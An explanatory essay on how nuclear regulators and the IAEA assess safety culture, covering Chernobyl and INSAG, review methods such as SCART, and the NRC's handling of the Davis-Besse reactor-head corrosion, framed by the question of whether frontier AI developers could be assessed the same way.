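# How nuclear regulators assess safety culture, and whether the same can be done at AI developers

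## What safety culture means and what a regulator can do about it

Safety culture is the set of shared values and behaviours that determine whether an organization puts safety ahead of competing goals such as output, schedule and cost. An international group of nuclear experts introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and several national regulators now examine a company's culture as well as its equipment and procedures. This practice raises the questions of whether an official can judge how seriously a company takes safety and whether anything should follow from that judgement.

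Few people in the nuclear field dispute that culture affects safety. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2024) traces many safety incidents to a compromised safety culture, sometimes at the regulator as well as at the operator. ENSI's *Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2016), the Swiss regulator's account of its own practice, notes wide agreement that culture matters but no consensus on how the concept can make complex systems safer. A regulator can therefore believe in safety culture but doubt that its inspectors can assess it, or trust their assessments but think that the company should be left to manage its own culture.

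Nobody may run a nuclear power station without a licence, which comes with conditions. The company that holds the licence, called the licensee, remains responsible for safety however closely the regulator watches. The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Great Britain. The NRC posts resident inspectors, who work at a plant permanently. It still required at least two at each operating plant when it revised its oversight in March 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards and guidance for its member states but licenses no plants.

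Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People now ask about the culture of these companies because much of what affects safety happens inside them before the public sees a product, including whether a worrying test result delays a launch and whether anyone listens to an engineer who objects. Incidents in 2026 involving the developers' own models have made the question more pressing. Culture is harder to assess at these companies than at a power station because they grow and reorganize quickly and nobody has settled what counts as safe practice in their field.

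### Culture, climate, systems and compliance

The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff jointly commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals". ONR's *Safety Culture* (2025) uses almost the same phrase, but its account begins with assumptions that people no longer notice they hold. According to ONR, these assumptions underpin the value people place on safety, which interacts with the organization's structures and management systems to produce norms of behaviour.

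Both agencies' definitions describe a good safety culture. ENSI sees a problem with this, which it traces to the early definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under that definition, a company that failed to put safety first would have no safety culture at all. ENSI prefers to say that every company has a safety culture, just as every company has an organizational culture, and that companies differ in how far theirs serves safety. On ENSI's usage, an inspector who finds that a company usually puts production ahead of safety has still found a safety culture and can describe it.

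Safety climate, which is what staff think and feel about safety at a given moment, is easier to assess than culture because a questionnaire can capture much of it. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) describes climate as shorter-lived than culture and as something people are more aware of. The two terms are often used interchangeably in the literature. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), for example, surveyed staff perceptions of this kind at 97% of US nuclear plants but called them safety culture. ONR commissioned a survey for British nuclear companies, the *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, and tells its users to rely on the results only alongside other data.

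A safety management system is, roughly, a company's written policies and procedures, its division of responsibilities and its audits. (The IAEA's glossary also includes staff, equipment and even organizational culture, which blurs the line between system and culture.) A company can have all of this in good order without the values to match. The IAEA's 2002 guidance lists the features of a good system, including measurable safety objectives, recorded risk assessments, regular audits and job-specific training, then states that even the complete set is not a safety culture, though it is an important part of one. A later IAEA brochure, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety*, warns that a well-implemented management system will still fail without leadership and cultural values behind it. In practice, system and culture are hard to separate, because how a company runs its system from day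 to day is evidence of its culture.

Compliance means meeting legal requirements and licence conditions. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein describes workers in New York who took off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses had steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. An inspector checking compliance would only record the breach, while someone interested in culture would want to know why the crew thought it reasonable, whether they had told anyone about the problem, and, if so, what their managers did.

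### Schein's three levels

Schein, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also developed the three-level model of culture that both the IAEA and ENSI build on.

Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see or hear. At a nuclear plant they include the safety policy on the wall, the award ceremonies, the state of the equipment and whether people wear their protective gear. Stated values (Schein calls them "espoused") are what people say they stand for, such as "safety is the top priority". Basic assumptions lie beneath both. They are beliefs that members of a group share so completely that nobody thinks to mention them. The IAEA's examples from 2002 include the beliefs that carelessness causes accidents, that targets cannot be met without taking risks, and that a properly designed plant is inherently safe. An IAEA leaflet gives a more consequential example, citing the agency's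 finding on the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident that people in Japan widely assumed their plants were so safe that an accident on that scale was unthinkable.

The levels can conflict. A company may declare that safety comes first while its employees take risks to meet production targets. The IAEA treats such a mismatch as a sign that some deeper assumption is driving what people do.

Inspectors have good access to artefacts, because observing them is most of the job. They have to ask about stated values. ENSI suggests questions such as what criteria a plant manager applies when deciding whether to shut down for a leak, or how an employee explains the repeated failure of a component. The answers depend on what people are prepared to reveal. Even full candour is not enough to uncover assumptions, because people cannot report a belief they do not know they hold. Packer (2002), in *A framework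 for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture*, found the industry's literature informative on artefacts and stated values but lacking in understanding of assumptions. In 2025, ONR still described assumptions as the most difficult element to uncover.

Outsiders can learn something about a group's underlying beliefs. Schein thinks questionnaires miss most of a culture and recommends group interviews instead. He describes how a consultant colleague asks front-line workers for the important rules of their work, then whether it is ever OK to break one of them. According to Schein, the workers invariably give examples, and the consultant asks why it was OK in that situation. Their answer tends to bring out what the group really believes. ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, uses a gentler method. It discusses a chosen question about culture with a licensee, keeps a record, and returns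 several weeks later with findings and hypotheses for the licensee to consider. It attaches no formal assessment to these discussions and keeps them separate from inspection.

Schein questions whether an organization has a single safety culture to assess. He sees at least three subcultures in every organization. Executives focus mostly on finances, engineers want to design human error out of the process, and operators cope with events the designers did not foresee. A member of an electric company crew told him that management might be right that one person could now do a two-person job, but that one person could not do it as safely. An assessor who talked only to executives would get a different picture from one who also talked to operators.

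This helps to explain why some nuclear agencies avoid giving a company's safety culture an overall grade. ENSI describes itself as "unwilling and unable" to make a general statement about an operator's culture. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2013) advises regulators to avoid conclusions such as "safety culture is good or bad". Regulators can still judge particular practices and describe patterns among them. This doesn't establish whether the company takes safety seriously, but it may be enough to act on.

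### What a regulator can do

Regulators have reason to act on safety culture because it may give early warning of problems. The IAEA wants regulators to look for hidden conditions that could reduce safety later, while the licensee still has time to correct them. Compliance checks find a problem only after someone has broken a requirement.

But ENSI points out that no regulation defines the right values, so inspectors have no fixed standard for judging a company's values. The regulator could also end up running the company. ENSI quotes the French regulator André-Claude Lacoste, who thought the biggest danger was an authority that thinks it knows how to guarantee safety culture, imposes its model on operators and considers the job done. Penalties can backfire, because people who expect to be punished for an error are less willing to report it.

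Regulators have settled on four broad responses, which differ in how far they intrude.

The mildest option is to state an expectation without giving it the force of law. The NRC did this in its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), which covers licensees, applicants for licences and suppliers of safety-related components, among others. The statement "does not impose requirements", according to an NRC press release, and in *Staff Requirements* (2011) the NRC's commissioners told their staff not to go beyond communication and education without further instructions. Such a statement takes little effort to issue and does not change who is responsible for safety, but the regulator cannot learn from it whether anyone has acted on it. According to an NRC brochure, the agency does not monitor the traits of good culture listed in the statement or track trends in them.

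A regulator can instead infer culture from the failings that its inspectors find in their ordinary work. The NRC has assessed aspects of culture at reactors through its inspection programme since 2006, a change that the agency's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* traces to the corrosion discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. An example from the IAEA shows how a regulator might make such an inference. An inspector sitting in on a training session hears trainees complain that they have no printed materials because the printer is broken. The regulator later learns from a company report that the training budget has fallen by a fifth. No rule forbids that, and the plant director produces minutes to show that managers considered the effects and cut only logistics. A review of past events then finds two errors by operators whose refresher training in radiation protection was overdue, although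 the delay did not directly cause either event. In interviews, the training staff say they are overloaded by new courses to write, the unfilled posts of two retired colleagues, high absenteeism and new quality assurance procedures. The regulator had criticized the quality of training in its previous annual report, and the company had responded by introducing new quality assurance procedures, apparently the same ones that are now adding to the load.

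None of the early facts would have justified action, but together they are evidence of how the company looks after training. Drawing that inference took several rounds and a good deal of judgement. The IAEA also warns that a single observation, such as workers ignoring a procedure, can have very different causes: the procedure may be out of date, supervisors may never visit the field, or the staff may have grown complacent. An inspector who settles on one cause too early risks having the company fix the wrong problem.

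In a direct assessment, the regulator, or a team it appoints, studies the culture through interviews, observation and sometimes surveys, without waiting for a failing. Bernard's *Safety Culture Oversight* (2018) describes an exchange in a control room at the start of a morning shift. When asked about the level in a tank, the operator in charge said he rarely took it into account because it was not in his procedure. The chief operator opened the technical specifications, the document that sets the plant's operating limits, and remarked that it gave only a minimum level. Neither man admitted to breaking a rule. The exchange illustrates how a crew may treat a reading that no checklist mentions, but assessors would need many more like it to establish a habit.

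The IAEA grades six approaches to overseeing safety culture. A dedicated on-site review is the only one it describes as giving a "realistic" picture, and the only one it rates as high effort. It rates the accuracy of information from routine inspections as "medium", provided that someone analyses the trends properly. Meetings with senior managers get the lowest grade, "limited". The grades are qualitative guidance, so they support only a rough ranking.

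The remaining option is to leave assessment to the industry and check that it is done. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, requires each licensee to build measures for observing, assessing and fostering a good safety culture into its management system, to report on them periodically, and to describe and assess aspects of its culture in the plant's periodic safety review. If a licensee voluntarily commissions a further assessment, ENSI treats that as an indication of how the licensee is meeting its responsibilities, but does not score the result. The IAEA rates the review of such assessments as medium in accuracy and low in effort, assuming the reviewers are experienced and skilled. The weakness of this approach is that a complacent company may overlook its own problems. A regulator can guard against this by asking for a study by an outside organization.

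In practice these approaches overlap, and the IAEA recommends combining them. Routine inspections gather evidence over a long period but in little depth, while an occasional on-site review examines safety culture more closely at a single point in time.

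## The IAEA's work on safety culture since Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the IAEA's Director General, introduced the term "safety culture" after Chernobyl. Its 1986 report examined how a reactor at the plant had exploded that April during a test of its emergency power supply.

INSAG based that report, known as INSAG-1, on what Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed the accident on an improbable series of rule violations by the operators. They also conceded that the reactor tended to surge in power when steam bubbles formed in its core, a flaw the Los Angeles Times covered at the time in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. They did not mention a fault in the control rods. INSAG found the account plausible and did not look for another, though it warned that a report written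 so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

### How INSAG revised its account of blame

Later Soviet inquiries cast doubt on much of this, and INSAG published a revision, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7.

The most important new information was about the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so should shut a reactor down when dropped into it. At Chernobyl, most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below them. When a fully raised rod began to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core, and for a moment the reaction there sped up. INSAG could not be certain what started the final power surge, but thought the rods had probably contributed decisively. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The reactor's chief design engineer told other plants about it and said he would change the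 design, but never did.

Several of the operators' supposed violations turned out not to be violations. No rule had forbidden them to run all eight main coolant pumps at once or to run the reactor continuously at low power, although INSAG thought there should have been a rule against the latter. They had switched off the emergency core cooling system because the test schedule required it, with the chief engineer's approval. INSAG still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". The operators had broken the rules by withdrawing too many control rods, and when they could not reach the planned power level, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping.

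INSAG therefore shifted much of the blame towards the designers and regulators. It found that safety culture was deficient throughout the Soviet nuclear organizations and described a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. It did not retract INSAG-1. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer and had an obvious personal interest in the question, disputed even the revised account in Nuclear Engineering International. Among other things, he disputed the usual explanation of how the coolant had behaved.

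INSAG kept its diagnosis of poor safety culture even though many of the facts it was based on had changed, which is a reason to be wary of using culture to explain an accident afterwards. INSAG accepted that the operators were allowed to switch off the emergency cooling and that doing so had not affected the accident, yet still took it as a sign of poor culture. That may be fair, since a permitted act can reveal a careless attitude, but it means that neither the rules nor the outcome could have shown INSAG's judgment to be wrong. The control rods are firmer evidence, because people in several organizations had been told of a dangerous fault in them and did not fix it.

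### Turning the idea into questions

In 1988 INSAG described safety culture in terms of personal dedication and "an all pervading safety thinking", which gave an assessor little to look for. Readers asked for a definition they could use to check whether a particular organization's culture was effective. INSAG responded in 1991 with INSAG-4, whose definition ENSI later criticized. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". Attention must therefore be proportionate to the risk, so a company that treated every minor defect as an emergency would not meet the definition.

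INSAG acknowledged that attitudes are intangible, so it looked for their visible effects and inferred the attitudes from them. To do this, it set out what it expected of people at each level.

INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, describes a good safety culture as one in which governments pass nuclear legislation and give regulators enough money, staff and freedom from interference. Companies adopt a safety policy that overrides production when necessary, and large ones set up an internal unit that reviews safety practices and reports to senior management. Managers define who is responsible for what, train staff to understand the consequences of mistakes, and do not base incentives on output alone. They treat errors mainly as lessons. They may discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but not in a way that encourages staff to hide mistakes. Individuals question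 a task before they begin, follow procedures carefully, and pass on what they learn. If a problem arises, they stop and think, which INSAG later said the Chernobyl crew had failed to do.

INSAG expected every organization to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of more than 140 numbered questions, over 100 of them about the company operating the plant. An assessor can answer some questions from records, for example how often production interferes with scheduled training, or whether the number of outstanding deficiencies is rising. Others call for examples, such as whether anyone can identify a case in which a candidate's attitude to safety was a significant factor in a promotion, or whether maintenance staff can list recent violations of the plant's operating limits and say what has been done to prevent a repetition. Some are hypothetical, such as what an operator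 would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake.

These questions let outsiders review an organization's safety culture. People asked for an example find it harder to answer with a slogan, and the assessor can check the example against a document or a colleague's account. But INSAG gave no scale for rating the answers. It intended the list to provoke thought and help organizations examine themselves, and warned against using it as a yes/no checklist. Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) still thought that the practical applications of safety culture had not been adequately summarized.

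### Which documents bind anyone

INSAG's reports are expert advice. INSAG-15, the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), explains safety culture in everyday language for operators and regulators. It distinguishes six levels of responsibility, from the board of directors to the shop floor.

The IAEA also publishes formal safety standards, in which requirements rank above guides. GS-R-3 (2006) set requirements for management systems. A guide published the same year, GS-G-3.1, listed five characteristics of a strong safety culture, such as clear accountability, and divided them into 37 attributes. GSR Part 2 replaced GS-R-3 in 2016. ICRPaedia, a reference site on radiological protection, takes its definition of safety culture from GSR Part 2. That definition is almost the same as INSAG's, but refers to "protection and safety" in general instead of nuclear plants.

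The requirements bind the IAEA in its own operations, but they bind states only in operations that the IAEA assists. Otherwise, each state decides whether to write them into its own rules. The guides are recommendations, as is the IAEA's 2013 guidance on how regulators should oversee a licensee's culture. In 2019, the agency also published *Guidelines for Safety Culture Self-Assessment for the Regulatory Body*, a sensible addition given INSAG's criticism of the Soviet regulator.

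The IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020) has even less standing, since it is a working document marked as not an official IAEA publication. Several frameworks were in use by then, including lists of traits from the NRC and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. Work on reconciling them began in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. The model lists the traits of a strong safety culture and gives examples of the behaviour that goes with them. The IAEA plans to adopt the model officially when it revises GS-G-3.1, and a draft of the new guide includes a safety culture framework as an appendix.

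The agency has also changed its view of what an assessor should examine. The IAEA's *Culture for Safety* leaflet, like ENSI, describes organizations as cultures that differ in how well they can meet safety requirements. This is a move away from treating safety culture as one component of an organization, alongside its strategy and technology. An assessor who accepts this has to examine how the company makes its business decisions as well as its safety programme.

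### How a culture review works

The IAEA's first service for reviewing safety culture was called ASCOT. Under its guidelines, reviewers were to examine the plant and its dealings with the regulator, corporate headquarters and supporting organizations. SCART (the Safety Culture Assessment Review Team) came next. In 2016 the agency replaced its guidelines with the *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines*, and the present service is called ISCA.

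The IAEA's *SCART Guidelines* (2008) describe how such a review worked. A nuclear facility or its government first requested the review and agreed on the funding. Six to twelve months before the review, IAEA staff visited the site, explained the method and settled with the host whether to survey the workforce. The host ran any survey itself and could ask the IAEA for advice. About two months before the reviewers arrived, the host sent them its organizational charts, business plan, safety policies and any earlier culture assessments.

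The team had a leader from the IAEA, a deputy and four to six other members. At least two reviewers had to be behavioural scientists, and none could come from the host country. The sample schedule allowed 14 days for the visit. The reviewers were to train together over the first weekend, then tour the plant and hear presentations from its managers. Six days of interviews and observation would follow. The team would wait until day 12 to interview senior managers, so that it could raise its findings with them.

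Interviews were the main source of evidence. Each lasted up to an hour and followed a list of themes, but the interviewer could pursue other topics that came up. At least half the interviewees had to come from operations and maintenance. Reviewers also watched shift changeovers, pre-job briefings and simulator training, and were supposed to do so without asking questions. They read most documents in advance and went back to them on site when what interviewees said seemed to contradict them.

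The reviewers then compared their evidence on each of the five characteristics in turn. Each afternoon they told one another what they had heard, without giving their opinions. That evening each reviewer wrote comments on the relevant attributes and rated them from 1 to 9, where a high score meant strong evidence of a good culture. The next morning the leader presented everyone's ratings and the median, and the team discussed them. This order was meant to stop a senior or forceful member from swaying the others before they had made up their own minds.

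Suppose four reviewers assess whether safety is a primary consideration in allocating resources, and give ratings of 3, 4, 7 and 8. The guidelines treated a gap of four points or more as considerable disagreement, so the team could not simply record the median of 5.5. It would try to find out why the ratings differed. One reviewer might have spoken to maintenance supervisors who were short of staff, and another to managers with a generous budget. If the team still could not agree, it would return to the question after meeting senior management or gather more evidence.

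Medians of 1 to 3 marked areas for improvement and led to recommendations, while medians of 7 to 9 indicated strengths. The guidelines advised against averaging the attributes' scores into a single index of safety culture, because some attributes matter more than others and they may depend on one another.

The team left a preliminary report with the plant. Management could comment on it, but the IAEA would make only editorial changes to the recommendations. The final version went to the plant and the national regulator, and the state decided whether anyone else would see it. A smaller team could return after 12 to 18 months to check what the plant had done.

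Today's reviews follow a similar pattern. The IAEA's *ISCA review mission* page describes visits of two to three weeks by at least two experts, at the request of a licensee. The experts use focus groups, questionnaires, interviews, observation and documents. They first use this material to form an "image" of the organization's culture and only then compare that image with the IAEA's characteristics and standards, which helps to keep description separate from judgement. A follow-up typically takes place after 18 to 24 months.

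The agency's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) also consider culture in their broader reviews of how plants operate. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) describe the programme as providing advice and assistance. The IAEA and the host agree in advance which areas the team will examine, and the host can request a short culture assessment as an additional module.

### Invitation and candour

None of these reviews carries a penalty. The SCART guidelines also ruled out ranking plants or attributing results to individuals, and the team kept its medians out of the report to prevent comparisons. Managers who have asked for a review, and staff who have little to fear from one, should speak more openly than they would to an inspector. This is plausible, but the guidelines assume it without comparing voluntary reviews with those imposed by a regulator.

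Some of the SCART arrangements probably made people less candid. Interviewers assured staff of confidentiality, but a senior plant employee attended the daily meetings where reviewers reported what they had heard, so someone with a serious complaint about management might reasonably have held back. According to the guidelines, only a questionnaire might guarantee anonymity, but the questionnaire was optional and the plant was responsible for it.

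Because the IAEA reviews plants only when invited, it also misses companies that do not ask. A complacent company has little reason to ask, and may do so only after an accident elsewhere. Requests for OSART missions increased after Fukushima, for example. The agency cannot make a plant carry out its recommendations, and the public cannot press the plant to do so if the state keeps the report private.

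INSAG's findings on Chernobyl suggest that advice is not enough. INSAG-7 noted that Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a good safety culture, but nobody enforced them. INSAG wanted a strong, independent regulator with the power to enforce such requirements. A visiting review team cannot replace that regulator, but it can provide a detailed account of a plant's culture for the regulator to act on. However, if regulators regularly used these reports as grounds for enforcement, plants would have less reason to invite a review, and their staff would have less reason to speak freely during one.

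## The NRC up to Davis-Besse, 1987 to 2004

The NRC had the powers that INSAG found lacking in the Soviet regulator, including the power to shut down a plant. From 1989 it also told plant owners that it expected them to foster a safety culture. But it did not inspect for one, and in 1998 its commissioners stopped funding work on a systematic way to judge plant management. The NRC regarded the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a good performer, but in 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid.

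### Sleeping operators and frightened workers

In 1987 the NRC discovered that control room staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. By 2004 the NRC had issued no other order of that kind to an operating plant, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (*Nuclear Regulation*, 2004).

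Reports of inattentive and unprofessional operators led the NRC to issue a policy statement on the conduct of operations in 1989. It was the first NRC policy document to mention safety culture, according to the NRC training text *Safety Culture in the ROP*. The agency said managers had a "duty and obligation" to foster such a culture at each plant and to provide a professional working environment. Like the 2011 statement, the 1989 statement was not binding, so an inspector could act against operators who slept at the controls but had no rule to cite against a company that had let its standards decline.

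Problems built up at the Millstone plant in Connecticut because workers feared retaliation if they reported them. Separate investigations by the plant's owner, a contractor and the NRC found this, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017). The licence for one of the plant's three reactors required spent fuel to cool for 150 hours before workers moved it to a storage pool. They often started earlier, and they routinely moved the whole core, although the plant's safety studies assumed that they would move only part of it. All three reactors were shut by early 1996, and one never restarted. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit group often critical of the NRC, adds that the agency had known about the early fuel transfers and tolerated them until its own Inspector General stepped in.

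The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, for the safety violations. It also fined the company for individual acts of retaliation and ordered it to hire an independent firm to oversee its employee concerns programme, which lets workers report problems without going through their supervisors.

In May 1996 the NRC published a second policy statement, on the freedom to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The agency expected every licensee to maintain what it called a safety-conscious work environment. *NRC Activities Leading Up to the Safety Culture Policy Statement* (Ibarra and Keefe, 2010) traces the statement to Millstone, although an NRC staff paper shows that the agency had been working on it since 1994.

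Retaliation is much easier to police than culture as a whole. It is a specific act against an identifiable person, and NRC regulations already protected employees from it. The agency had no comparable rule about how managers should weigh safety against cost.

### The 1998 decision on assessing management

The NRC came under pressure to look more closely at the people running the plants. In December 1996 the consulting firm Arthur Andersen advised it to track leading indicators, or early signs of decline, suggesting management effectiveness as one. In May 1997 GAO recommended that every inspection programme include an assessment of managers' competence and performance. Congress had already told the NRC to study whether to license plant managers, and the agency reported in 1981 that the existing literature was too thin to develop acceptable alternatives.

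NRC staff held two workshops in 1997. Participants at the first broadly agreed that management and organization affect how well people and equipment perform. After the second workshop and a study of inspection records from eight nuclear facilities, the staff concluded that they could infer something about management from ordinary inspections, but that these inferences probably would not warn of a decline.

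*Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management* (Callan, 1998), by the NRC's senior staff official, then gave the commissioners five options. NRC staff rated each option on how well it would reveal declining performance earlier than existing assessments did, and on how likely the NRC was to implement it successfully.

| Option | What the NRC would do | Value as early warning | Chance of success |
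|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect plant performance and draw no conclusions about management | Not applicable | High |
| 2 | Infer the quality of management from those inspections | Low | High |
| 3 | Send trained inspectors to look for specific signs of management performance | Medium | High |
| 4 | Assess management directly, including safety culture, against new regulations | High | Medium |
| 5 | Assess the competence of managers against new regulations | Unknown | Low |

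The fourth option would have cost about $2 million for the new rule and guidance, not counting staff time, and would have taken many inspectors away from examining plant performance. The agency's lawyers did not object to the paper but warned that the last two options raised significant legal issues.

On 29 June 1998 the commissioners approved only part of the second option. Staff could go on inferring management performance from inspections and events, an approach they had rated low as an early warning. The NRC cut off money for developing a more systematic method for that year and the next two, and told staff not to use management performance as an input to leading indicators.

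The commissioners initially disagreed. Chairman Jackson wanted better guidance and a report on whether direct indicators of safety culture existed. Commissioner Diaz wanted staff to stop drawing any conclusions about management. Commissioners Dicus and McGaffigan favoured keeping current practice, and all four accepted that position in the final text (Hoyle, 1998).

The commissioners gave no reasons in their memorandum. The NRC (2004) gave two reasons six years later, in a letter answering GAO's criticism over Davis-Besse. It said that the Commission had decided against routine evaluations of safety culture because of their "subjective nature", and that direct involvement in a company's culture and organization "crosses over to a management function". The option the commissioners chose implies a third reason, that the effects of poor management should show up in things inspectors can measure,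 such as broken equipment and operator errors.

The worry about subjectivity had some merit, since Callan's staff doubted that they could easily develop a defensible technical basis for new rules. The objection about interference is weaker. GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to monitor trends in culture, which would not require the agency to tell companies how to organize themselves. The belief that bad management would show in measured performance might well be true, but, as the NRC's staff had told the commissioners, the measurements could come too late to be of much use.

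### What the new oversight system measured

The NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, its present system for inspecting and rating reactors, in April 2000. The ratings drew on inspectors' findings and on indicators that companies reported themselves, such as unplanned changes in power, failures of important systems and leakage of reactor coolant. The NRC coded the results Green, White, Yellow or Red in order of increasing safety significance. It planned to concentrate enforcement on the issues that mattered most to risk (NRC, 1999).

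The design of the NRC's oversight did cover some aspects of safety culture. McKenna (2023), in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*, notes that it included three "cross-cutting areas" from the start: human performance, the handling of problems, and the freedom to raise concerns. But neither the inspections nor the indicators assessed safety culture directly. GAO found that the NRC had assumed its oversight would reveal culture problems.

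The new process also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Inspectors would no longer report a persistent nuisance that broke no limit, so a colleague reading the reports later could not see that it had lasted for years.

Other changes reduced what the NRC could learn. In 2000 it dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled acid corrosion, which inspectors had rarely used because other work took priority. In 1999 it had abolished an office of about 33 staff that analysed operating experience across the industry and had also worked on assessing management. GAO notes that the office had never flagged acid corrosion as a problem needing much more attention, so its loss may have mattered less than it appears.

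### How the reactor head corroded

FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, a pressurized water reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The reactor's fuel sat in a steel vessel filled with hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, or head, was 18 feet across and weighed 80 tons. It was made of about six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through the head, most of them for the control rods.

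The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When such water leaks from a reactor, it usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals that do not corrode steel. But if some of it stays liquid, the acid becomes concentrated and can eat away carbon steel at up to four inches a year, according to a 1987 industry study. Two plants found serious corrosion on their vessel heads that year, and in 1988 the NRC asked companies to set up programmes to control it.

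The NRC had also known since the 1980s that the nickel alloy used for the nozzles could crack. It did not consider this urgent, because the cracks grew slowly and ran lengthwise, which made a nozzle unlikely to snap off. French regulators took the cracks more seriously and required such extensive inspections that plant operators found it cheaper to replace the heads.

Water leakage from unidentified sources at Davis-Besse rose in mid-1998 from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy traced much of this to a faulty valve, which it repaired in 1999, but the rate then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, well above its old level. The NRC did not press the matter because its limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the worst corrosion had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, so a plant could stay well within the limit while its vessel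 head corroded.

The NRC also had a stricter rule that allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, which includes the vessel, its head and the nozzles. A company that found such a leak had to shut the reactor down within 36 hours, but it could usually confirm one only by shutting the reactor down and looking.

Other signs were easier to see. Boric acid settled on the coolers that circulated air inside the containment building. Workers had seldom needed to clean the coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine maintenance task. The radiation monitors' filters, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times and collected rust particles. NRC inspectors recorded the clogged filters and rust in 1999, credited the company with trying hard to find the cause, and described the problem as a distraction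 for plant staff.

A FirstEnergy official said that during the refuelling shutdown of 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember the report, but told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant. Both inspectors said they would have assumed that the company would clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy cleaned only part of the head, though it recorded the work as complete. Workers could reach the head only through openings of five by seven inches. For more than a decade the company had put off a modification that would have improved access, mainly because of the cost, and in 2000 the workers had only as much time to clean as the restart schedule allowed.

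### The delayed shutdown

In the spring of 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles instead of along them. Such a crack can cause a nozzle to break off. In August the NRC asked the companies whose reactors were most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the following spring.

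The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leakage. Staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but according to GAO, the agency believed it could not enforce the ban on leakage without direct proof of a leak, which it could not get while the reactor was running. The NRC disputes this account. It says that nobody raised a legal objection to the order and that it did not drop the order for lack of a legal basis.

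At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by 16 February 2002, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days. An NRC official called the measures "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

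The NRC also relied on a risk calculation, though how heavily is disputed. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break off and cause a loss of coolant, and a 1 in 370 chance that this would damage the reactor core. Together these give a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. GAO pointed out that the NRC's guidance generally ruled out changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 to the risk. The NRC replied that the annual figure was only an intermediate step, because the reactor would run for about seven more weeks, and that the added risk was therefore around 1 in 200,000. GAO's consultants raised the more basic objection that the calculation behind both figures left out corrosion.

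The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this. GAO could not determine who was right because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision.

### What workers found

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles. In early March they discovered a cavity about the size of a football, where the acid had eaten about six inches into the carbon steel.

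Only the stainless steel lining, three-sixteenths of an inch thick, remained at that spot. Its designers had not intended it to hold pressure. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out that the lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking, but had withstood more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. If the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. Jan Strassma of the NRC told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that those systems could have handled the loss, though it would have been a significant challenge. Lochbaum doubted that they would have worked. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but warned that it knew little about how quickly the cracks and corrosion would have spread.

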